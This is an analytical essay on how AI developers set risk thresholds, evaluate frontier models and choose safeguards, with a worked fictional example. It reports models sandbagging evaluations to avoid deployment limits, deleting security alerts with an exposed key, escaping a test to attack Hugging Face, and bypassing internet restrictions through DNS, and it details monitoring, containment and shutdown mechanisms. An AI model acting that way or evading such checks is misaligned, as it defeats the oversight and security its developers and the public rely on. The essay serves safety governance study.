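OpenAI's two harm levels allow a rough check on whether staff calculated the capability thresholds from the harm. The upper two tiers for cyber and biological risks in the Frontier Governance Framework closely follow the wording of High and Critical, even though that document counts far smaller harms. If staff had calculated the thresholds, so large a difference should usually have moved them. The match suggests that staff instead began by describing abilities that worried them, and that the number of deaths had little influence on where the thresholds fell. The wording might still match under a calculation, because a novice who makes a known biological weapon might kill 50 people or 5,000, and one description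 could serve for both.

### Choosing tests, scores and margins

The team now needs tests that show when a model is approaching the threshold. Campos and colleagues suggest identifying which tasks matter through a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates separately and revise them after seeing the group's answers. The experts might identify the cybersecurity tasks a model would have to complete to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large US company. Staff could then build a test from those tasks, and its results would be tied to a real-world risk from the start, unlike those of an ordinary benchmark.

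Most teams have to compromise between realism and speed. OpenAI's biological tests check whether a model gives useful information, including help with failed laboratory procedures, and whether it can use tools, such as those for ordering materials online. These tests are cheaper than watching novices in a laboratory, but they omit what people learn only by handling the equipment. OpenAI now relies on automated tests for every covered release because it releases models more often. Staff choose how far to back up these tests with slower studies, and in doing so decide how much uncertainty the public should bear so that a product can ship on time.

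The team then sets the indicative score, which is the test result that counts as a warning. OpenAI wants tests with high precision, meaning few false alarms, and high recall, meaning few missed dangers. For a given test, lowering the indicative score will usually catch more dangerous models but also flag more harmless ones, so the choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. A false alarm takes up the company's time and may keep a useful tool from researchers, while a missed danger mainly harms people who had no say in the decision. METR found that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most companies. A fixed number is harder to explain away afterwards, but its usefulness depends on the quality of the estimate behind it.

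Suppose Larch's experts think that a model scoring 80 per cent on the laboratory questions would give a novice a one-in-three chance at each stage. The team might set the indicative score at 70 per cent, leaving a ten-point margin for error. The size of the margin should depend on how uncertain the experts are, how much better attackers might be than testers at drawing out a model's abilities, and how much the model could improve before the next test. Anthropic's early rule of testing for trouble at a sixth of the worrying level of effective compute was a similar margin, measured in computing power.

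Developers can also add a margin through the burden of proof. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also notes that some tests can help rule a capability out but cannot establish that a model has it, so a high score leaves the question open. Staff still have to decide whether to treat a model as over the threshold when the evidence is inconclusive, and for how long. A margin wide enough to cover every uncertainty would put ordinary models over the threshold, and people would soon stop taking the warning seriously.

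### Tying danger to safeguards

Larch's limit of 0.004 held only as long as safeguards stopped 95 per cent of attempts. Campos and colleagues build this dependence into their method by translating the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for a key risk indicator and one for a key control indicator. The risk indicator is a sign of danger, most often a model's score on a test, and the control indicator shows how well the safeguards work. When a model reaches the risk threshold, the developer must have reached the matching control threshold.

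Their example, also fictional, uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60 per cent, the developer must maintain security at level 3 of a published scale to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent per year. For misuse by customers, a control indicator might be the number of conversations per month in which users get around a model's refusals.

A team that has fixed any two of the tolerance, the risk score and the control score can calculate the third. Larch's team started with the tolerance and the filter and worked out the permitted ability. It could also start with the model it has. If Larch gave attackers a success rate of 0.02, the safeguards would have to stop 99 per cent of attempts to stay within one chance in 1,000. Under this method, a developer that cannot meet the required control score must pause development until it can. Campos and colleagues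 note that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer mostly has to adjust the capability.

They also compare the overall tolerance to a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities. If Larch's team assigned half of its one in 1,000 to cyberattacks, the limit for biological attacks would fall from 0.004 to 0.002. US rocket launch regulators did the reverse when they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The total barely changed, but operators could now accept more risk from one hazard if they reduced the risk from another. How an AI company divides its budget would depend partly on which products it wants to sell, since Campos and colleagues list strategic priorities among the considerations. A safety team that divided the budget without direction would therefore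 be ranking the company's business priorities as well as its risks.

Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the final training run. Security improvements take a long time, and staff who set the thresholds early face less pressure from a release date. Developers can use past trends to forecast which risk scores a new model is likely to reach.

OpenAI's staff require each safeguard to reach a level of effectiveness that is close to a control indicator, but they have no stated tolerance from which to derive it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch complained that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance and concluded that the framework doesn't commit the company to much. Other developers have the same gap. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a threshold for dangerous capabilities from a threshold for acceptable deployment,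 which a model must meet with its safeguards in place. Its members state the deployment threshold in phrases such as "appropriately mitigate" and "effectively reduce".

### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

A company that writes down a risk threshold can use it in two ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. One is to base decisions directly on it. Before a release, staff estimate the model's risk and compare it with the threshold, and if the risk is too high they add safeguards and estimate again. Other industries usually use thresholds this way. Exceeding the threshold could block the release automatically, or it could only require staff to notify the board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

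Staff can also use the risk threshold indirectly, as they did for Larch. They use it in advance to decide which capabilities should trigger which safeguards, then compare test results with those capability thresholds. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies rely mainly on this indirect use and, for now, let risk estimates inform but not determine decisions about thresholds and releases.

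They prefer capability thresholds because capabilities are much easier to measure than risks. There are few past disasters to count, and nobody has all the relevant information, since developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on attackers and society's weak points. Larch's figure of five attempts per year was a guess, and a real team's might not be much better. A capability threshold lets staff act without that figure, and two laboratories can run the same test and compare results.

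A risk threshold is defined in terms of the outcomes people care about. Developers can apply the same standard to a biological attack and a cyberattack, whereas separately written capability thresholds may permit far more danger in one area than in another. Developers also remain free to find better safeguards. Because staff set the threshold before they see the results, they cannot look at a finished model and decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable.

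Developers can still meet a risk threshold by making optimistic assumptions, and Koessler and colleagues propose outside assessors and checks by regulators to prevent this. The weakness is serious, but capability thresholds share more of it than their apparent measurability suggests. A test score can be measured, but deciding whether it amounts to "meaningful" help for a novice requires a judgement about people, laboratories and likely success that the threshold leaves unstated. A risk estimate requires much the same judgement.

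A written tolerance is worth having even when the estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten, because people who dispute an estimate can recalculate the limit. Someone who believes there are 500 attackers can put that number into Larch's calculation and see the limit fall to 0.0004, but there is nothing to recalculate if they disagree with OpenAI about "meaningful". The figure should not decide a release on its own, since it would look more precise than it is, but directors and regulators would be able to see which assumption they were being asked to accept.

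*People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026, calls for shared capability thresholds across the industry. OpenAI would base these on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models. The proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

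Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number, but it is only indirectly related to any particular harm. It does not distinguish a model that is good at chemistry from one that is good at law. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that Pachocki himself acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

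Koessler and colleagues faced a similar problem with the computing power used in training, which regulators can measure easily but is only a loose indicator of risk. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models that need closer examination, and base decisions about safeguards on other measures. Developers could reasonably use perplexity the same way, to decide when to pause and examine a model, but staff would still need a threat model and a risk tolerance to decide whether it was safe to continue.

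## Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold

After testing a new model, staff have to decide whether it has crossed a capability threshold. A low score can rule this out, but a high score usually can't confirm it, because the real task is harder than the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the problem in detail. A system card is a report that a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex is a model for writing software, and OpenAI needed to know whether it had reached High in cybersecurity. Staff studied past cyberattacks that involved severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced ways to exploit software flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. They chose a test for each skill and described its weaknesses:

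- Capture the Flag is a set of hacking puzzles. It tests isolated skills along routes that the puzzle's author planned.
- CVE-Bench asks a model to find and exploit real flaws in web applications. It leaves out operating systems, where a flaw is more useful to a serious attacker.
- Cyber Range has a model attack a simulated network, which lacks the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target.

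OpenAI concluded that a model must excel at all three tests to count as High, but that excelling is not enough.

Tests of similar skills can also give conflicting results. Every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the median expert score of 22.1 per cent on a set of virology questions, but none reached the median expert's 42 per cent on questions about errors in published laboratory protocols. Both tests involve working out why an experiment went wrong, and staff have to decide which is closer to the help a novice weapon-maker would need.

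### How hard the testers try

Scores also depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials, which is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. CVE-Bench measures how often a single attempt succeeds, which is relevant to an attacker who must avoid attention. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results after tens of hours of work on hard problems, so a shorter test would have missed those results.

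Anthropic's 2025 policy required staff to test models without their safety training, because an attacker might get around it or steal the model. Staff also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as better software tools, further training and expert prompting. In October 2024, Anthropic had admitted that some of its earlier tests lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

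A model may also deliberately underperform on tests. Apollo Research, an outside tester, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning included discussion of avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, so refusals can't hide an ability. Deliberately wrong answers are harder to handle because they look like a lack of knowledge.

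Under the frameworks, developers are expected to judge all the evidence, which at OpenAI includes how reliable the tests are. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff had to argue that they had identified the main threats, that good tests showed the model lacked the necessary skills, and that realistic attackers could not draw those skills out. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument succeeded, and had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing a model.

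### Acting on what staff cannot rule out

Under the "cannot rule out" rule, a developer treats a threshold as crossed unless its staff can show that the model is below it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would act "as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if its staff could not show this. OpenAI applied the same rule to individual models and later put it in a formal document.

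Taken literally, the rule would cover almost every model, since no test can reduce the probability of a dangerous ability to zero. Staff must therefore treat some probability as small enough to ignore. The rule doesn't include this cutoff, but a simple calculation shows what it should depend on.

Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *H* the harm they would be expected to avert if it has. The company pays *C* either way. On average, the safeguards avert *p* × *H*. They are worthwhile when:

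*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

Suppose safeguards for an imaginary model, Larch, cost $10 million and would avert $1 billion of expected harm if Larch had crossed the threshold. The safeguards break even if there is a 1 per cent chance that Larch has crossed it ($10 million ÷ $1 billion). If staff put the chance at 3 per cent, the safeguards avert $30 million of harm on average, three times their cost. At half a per cent, they avert $5 million, half their cost.

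The $1 billion is the product of three guesses, that an attack would cause $20 billion of damage, that a dangerous Larch would have a 10 per cent chance of enabling one, and that the safeguards would prevent half of those attacks. If the safeguards prevented only a tenth of the attacks, the expected harm averted would fall to $200 million and the break-even probability would rise to 5 per cent.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the company expected to bear only $50 million of the $1 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers, its break-even probability would be 20 per cent. For any probability between 1 and 20 per cent, the safeguards would be worthwhile for society but would, on average, lose the company money.

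Safeguards burden other people too. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24 per cent of the responses that OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor flagged were ones it was meant to catch. Part of the burden of the false alarms falls on people doing legitimate security work. The formula also treats a small chance of catastrophe as equivalent to a guaranteed loss of the same expected size. Anyone who thinks catastrophes deserve extra weight would act at a lower probability.

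Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework gives a break-even probability. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff had to show that a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold, which could mean a chance of 1 per cent or 20. The directors approved that wording, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer implicitly decided what probability was low enough whenever they accepted the evidence. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders make the same kind of decision when they review a rating, and they can do so without discussing a percentage.

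### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed the protections but could not rule out that it did.

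Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some weapons-related test tasks. Some outside experts who tried to misuse it reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *TIME* the model had been more effective than earlier ones at advising novices on making biological weapons. This evidence shows that the ability was growing, but comparing a model with an older one doesn't show how far it is from the threshold. Staff were more confident about Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model whose results did not approach the level of concern.

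The rule also helped Anthropic release Opus 4 sooner. Assessing a model takes longer as it nears a threshold, and staff were still evaluating Opus 4 at launch. With ASL-3 protections in place, the company could release the model before determining whether they were required, and remove them later if they proved unnecessary.

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for users, High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In Fortune (2025), the safety researcher Keren Gu said the company had activated safeguards anyway, and a colleague thought releasing the model without them would have been deeply irresponsible. In August, OpenAI used almost the same wording about the lack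 of definitive evidence for GPT-5's reasoning model.

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological dangers, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies require. However, "no definitive evidence" could describe a 2 or a 60 per cent chance that the model has crossed the threshold. More testing might narrow the range, but the decisive experiment would be to ask novices to make a weapon, which no responsible developer would do.

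### Two judgements in February 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity and the first to pass all three tests. It succeeded in 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, up from eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High but expected models to cross the threshold soon.

The difference on CVE-Bench was much smaller, at 90 per cent against 87. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. CVE-Bench measures consistency, and OpenAI gives a lack of consistency as its example of how the older model fell short. If this test alone had separated the models, a few attempts would have changed the rating, but the larger gain on Cyber Range makes the decision easier to defend.

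Staff also had to decide what counted as a success. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, then found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the task. OpenAI's staff had exposed the key by mistake, so they fixed the error and ran the scenario again. The model failed the corrected version, and staff recorded that as the result. OpenAI described the model's behaviour as realistic, and real networks contain similar mistakes, so the official result may understate what the model could do.

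Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. Its *Model Evaluation* found the model broadly similar to its predecessors. The model could not complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, and Irregular described the High rating as a conservative way to deploy it. Fortune quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman describing GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits 'high'", but OpenAI wrote in the system card only that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

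Five days later, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, though it admitted that this finding was more subjective than it liked. A model would cross the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. Under the 2025 policy, staff could rule this out by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Once models can do those tasks, staff have to judge how much of a researcher's job the tests don't measure.

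Anthropic therefore did not rely on such judgements alone. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 with the announcement. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. The sabotage report served a similar purpose, so Anthropic took a precaution without treating the threshold as crossed. That was sensible, but it leaves unclear how much doubt would have triggered the formal rule.

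### Astra

OpenAI went from doubt to a definite finding on Astra in less than a month. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that staff had concluded the night before, from a few days of test results and experts' assessments, that they could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

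By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that Astra's training data might have included material from the test, so they built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

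A cybersecurity threshold can be easier to confirm than a biological one because staff can safely watch a model break into a test machine. They still had to interpret the definition, which a model can meet by developing exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems. A browser and an operating system are strong examples of critical systems, but two may not count as "many".

Critics thought OpenAI had reached this point earlier. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, not Astra, and they had escaped their test through a previously unknown flaw. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several safety experts believed these models had met the Critical definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the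 definition but said the phrase about severity levels left room for dispute.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating, and on 7 August it still listed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Johnston's doubt about the wording is a reason to question whether the break-in proved a Critical capability. But under the "cannot rule out" rule, the company needed a good reason to believe the models were below the threshold. A successful attack on another company made it harder to show that they were, particularly for the unreleased model.

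### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project claimed OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in February without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its framework requires before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. Under the California law, which took effect in January 2026, companies that break their own frameworks can face fines in the millions of dollars.

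OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said these safeguards were needed only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

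Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have changed it before the release if the company meant something else. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

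OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as safety policy. A model that can hack but loses track of its plan after an hour is less likely to escape or sabotage research. A July 2025 post, *ChatGPT Agent*, had already called the trigger for these safeguards ambiguous. It took autonomy to be the main ability involved, which gives OpenAI's reading some support, but complained that the company did not appear to measure it. OpenAI therefore had public notice of the problem more than six months before the release, but did not publish its interpretation until the system card for the model that needed it.

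The evidence is a greater weakness in OpenAI's case. OpenAI treated the hacking threshold as crossed because it could not rule out that the model had reached it. For autonomy, it wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability and acknowledged that it lacked a robust test. Yet the same system card reports that the Cyber Range results suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy" and that government testers found the model kept making progress for tens of hours. These results don't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could have carried out a long campaign of sabotage, but they make it hard to rule out. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

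Johnston raised the issue again after the attack on Hugging Face, in which the models reportedly operated independently for days. He told Nolan that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

### When the safeguards are not ready

Precaution costs a company little if it has already built the safeguards. A sceptic could therefore suspect that developers adopt the "cannot rule out" rule when they are ready and demand stronger evidence when they are not. The recorded decisions give this suspicion some support:

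| Decision | How the company treated the uncertainty | State of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons, May 2025 | Acted because it could not rule out the need | Anthropic had decided to prepare them after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| ChatGPT agent, biology, July 2025 | Acted without definitive evidence | OpenAI had described its preparations in June |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity, February 2026 | Acted because it could not rule out High | OpenAI had worked on them for months |
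| GPT-5.3-Codex, autonomy, February 2026 | Did not act, because it had no evidence of the ability | OpenAI's internal monitoring was not yet adequate |
| Astra, cybersecurity, August 2026 | Acted because it could not rule out Critical | OpenAI was still strengthening them and paused some work |

Both companies prepared for their ratings before giving them. Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model before it had determined that the model needed it, partly for practice. Bloomberg reported on 10 December 2025 that OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk, nearly two months before OpenAI gave a model that rating.

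Anthropic also made its security target slightly easier to reach. On 14 May 2025, in the month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security measures had to withstand. It called this a minor revision. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

The GPT-5.3-Codex release is the strongest evidence for the sceptic, because OpenAI treated the two uncertainties differently in a single document. When the model was used internally, OpenAI monitored its work only afterwards, and admitted that this did not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal report on safeguards. If OpenAI had decided that it could not rule out long-range autonomy, it would have needed protections that it did not have.

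Astra is evidence on the other side. OpenAI had not finished the necessary safeguards, and its framework did not yet specify them for a Critical model, but the company applied the rule and paused some of its own work. It separately paused training for two weeks, partly in response to the Hugging Face attack, so doubts about Astra can't explain all of the delay. When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it also said that it now judged the safeguards sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would not give a date for the general release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra had been released.

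The break-even calculation shows how a company could follow this pattern without acting in bad faith. Suppose safeguards would avert $1 billion of harm if Larch is dangerous. If its filter is ready and costs $10 million to run, the break-even probability of danger is 1 per cent. If the filter is not ready and the company would have to delay the release at a cost of $300 million, the break-even probability is 30 per cent. Staff who see a 5 per cent chance of danger would use the filter in the first case and release Larch without it in the second, although the model is equally dangerous in both.

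A framework is supposed to require safeguards before anyone knows how inconvenient they will be. Waiting can also be worth the cost when the potential harm is unlikely but large. If the capability could lead to $100 billion of avoidable harm, a $300 million delay would be worthwhile even if the probability of that harm were only 0.3 per cent.

A company could guard against the bias by having staff record their estimate of *p* before they learn whether the safeguards are ready, and by having someone else estimate *C*. Preparing early would still make precaution easier, as it should, and a reviewer could check the recorded estimate to see whether staff who said "we have no evidence" meant a chance of one in 1,000 or one in ten.

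## How deployment limits are chosen

When staff find that a model has crossed a capability threshold, they know it needs safeguards, but they must still decide who may use it, for what purposes and under which protections. They do this by considering the ways the model could cause harm and finding a rule to block each one.

### From a finding to a set of rules

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff choose limits separately for each deployment, because the dangers depend on how people can access the model. A chat service gives an attacker only the model's answers. If customers can retrain the model, they may be able to remove its refusals. If the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can no longer monitor how people use it. Allowing retraining or publishing the weights can require a new review, even though the model is the same.

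For each route to harm, staff choose a safeguard, a way to measure it and a level it must reach. Against malicious users, OpenAI's staff can make three kinds of claim: that users cannot get dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access will not misuse it. A plan for the imaginary model Larch might look like this, with measures adapted from OpenAI's examples and invented targets:

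| Route to harm | Safeguard | Measure | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice words a request so that the model does not refuse | Filter on requests and answers | Share of expert attempts stopped | 95 in 100 |
| Someone publishes a new trick for beating the filter | Staff on call to fix it | Time from report to fix | 24 hours |
| A banned user returns under other names | Identity checks | Accounts that testers open without detection | Fewer than three a month |
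| A customer retrains Larch to remove its refusals | Retraining only for vetted laboratories | Abuse detected as access widens | None before the next group joins |

Vetted access is the hardest of these to test in advance. The only test OpenAI suggests is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse, so the company finds out whether it trusted the right people only after they have the model.

Staff then estimate the residual risk. Suppose Larch's filter stops 95 per cent of attempts to get weapons advice, and monitoring catches 80 per cent of the remaining users before they can do harm. If the two safeguards work independently, 1 per cent of attempts succeed (0.05 × 0.2). But the monitor, like the filter, is an AI model, so a request disguised well enough to get past the filter may also get past the monitor. If monitoring catches only 20 per cent of the users who get past the filter, 4 per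 cent of attempts succeed (0.05 × 0.8), even though each safeguard could still pass when tested separately.

OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on a model with safeguards switched on. In 2025 it called this "flawed" and began assessing each safeguard separately. A low score on the rerun shows that the model refused the test's questions, but this is weak evidence that it would refuse an attacker who keeps rewording them.

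When the Safety Advisory Group recommends release, further testing or different terms, it must try to make its recommendation as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This makes it easier to recommend restricting a model than delaying its release, because anyone who wants a delay has to explain why a narrower limit wouldn't be enough.

### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

OpenAI can release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical must meet the same standard during development. OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice when it announced this version of the framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

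Most of those requirements concern evidence. Staff must match safeguards to routes, measure them, and disclose notable limitations. The advisory group can recommend release only if it is confident in the result. If staff later find reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, they must review whether the protections are still sufficient.

The standard is circular. According to the framework's appendix, staff meet it by showing that their claims "sufficiently" address all plausible known routes to severe harm, but the framework sets no maximum for the remaining risk and does not define how confident the group must be. Because the standard covers only known routes, a safety team could document every route on its list and still miss the one an attacker uses. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test through a previously unknown flaw.

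The minimum protections also differ by subject. A model rated High in biology needs security against theft and safeguards against misuse before outside release. For AI self-improvement, the framework lists only security controls at the High level. GPT-6.2 Astra later became OpenAI's first released model with a High rating in self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI also increased monitoring and checked the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend), but doubts that these steps would be enough in a truly dangerous case.

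The standard OpenAI wrote in April 2025 is flexible enough to let staff respond to attacks that nobody foresaw at the time. But two teams could also choose very different protections for the same model and both claim to comply, and an outsider would struggle to prove either wrong.

### Limits on training

During research, when a model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. In its 18 November 2026 post, the company wrote that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. It based this on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and on its models' attack on Hugging Face in July.

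OpenAI now uses three barriers. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network controls cut the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. The company tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

Models used in research may need tighter limits than models released to the public. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives OpenAI's reasons. Models in research have not finished their safety training, and they take vast numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Researchers also run larger experiments than customers do, such as one that used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

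In August, OpenAI also announced targets for how quickly staff must respond when containment fails, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Classifiers look for suspicious patterns inside the model as it produces each small unit of text, and automated investigators examine anything they flag. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

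On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot, using a gap in the settings for DNS, which translates internet names into addresses. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. The automatic shutdown had failed, and OpenAI acknowledged "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

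Detection therefore worked well within its target, and the problem was in deciding to stop. The August rule appears to have required a pause after half an hour, because the alert was genuine. Staff were unsure whether to act even though they already had a limit that covered the situation.

OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a model. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job has an identifier, and the software running the model checks that the job still has permission before producing more output, so the stop does not depend on code written by the researchers running the job. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

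CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something gives the order. A faster switch would have done little about the confusion in September. A more relevant change, reported by 日本時事新聞, is that a job now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, without staff having to decide.

OpenAI also replayed records of the July attack through the new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI strengthened the system after that attack, so the replay is weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind of escape.

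### The two training pauses

A company can also pause training. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI cited concerns about the July attack and preliminary evidence that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It presented the changes as part of a general tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

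EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman attributed the August decision to a commitment to intervene when capabilities begin to outpace the company's ability to keep models safe. That commitment does not specify when to resume training. OpenAI allowed paused Astra work to restart once its computing environment met the new security standard, which staff can check item by item. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller experiments, and someone had to judge how much was enough.

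OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while staff investigated the DNS breach. They then blocked the route in two independent layers. OpenAI presents this pause, the rule against live internet access and the response targets as company decisions and does not attribute them to a named person. The November post gives the advisory group and the directors' safety committee roles in the general process, but those roles do not show who ordered a particular limit.

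### Limits on internal use and release

Once OpenAI deploys a model internally, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Containment offers less protection at this stage, so the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls over individual actions.

Before this change, staff test whether the model gets around security restrictions. They also recreate past sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. Employees get the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public. Those using Codex must normally switch on Auto-Review, which checks potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user. Monitoring at this stage is aimed especially at detecting models that send confidential data to unauthorised places.

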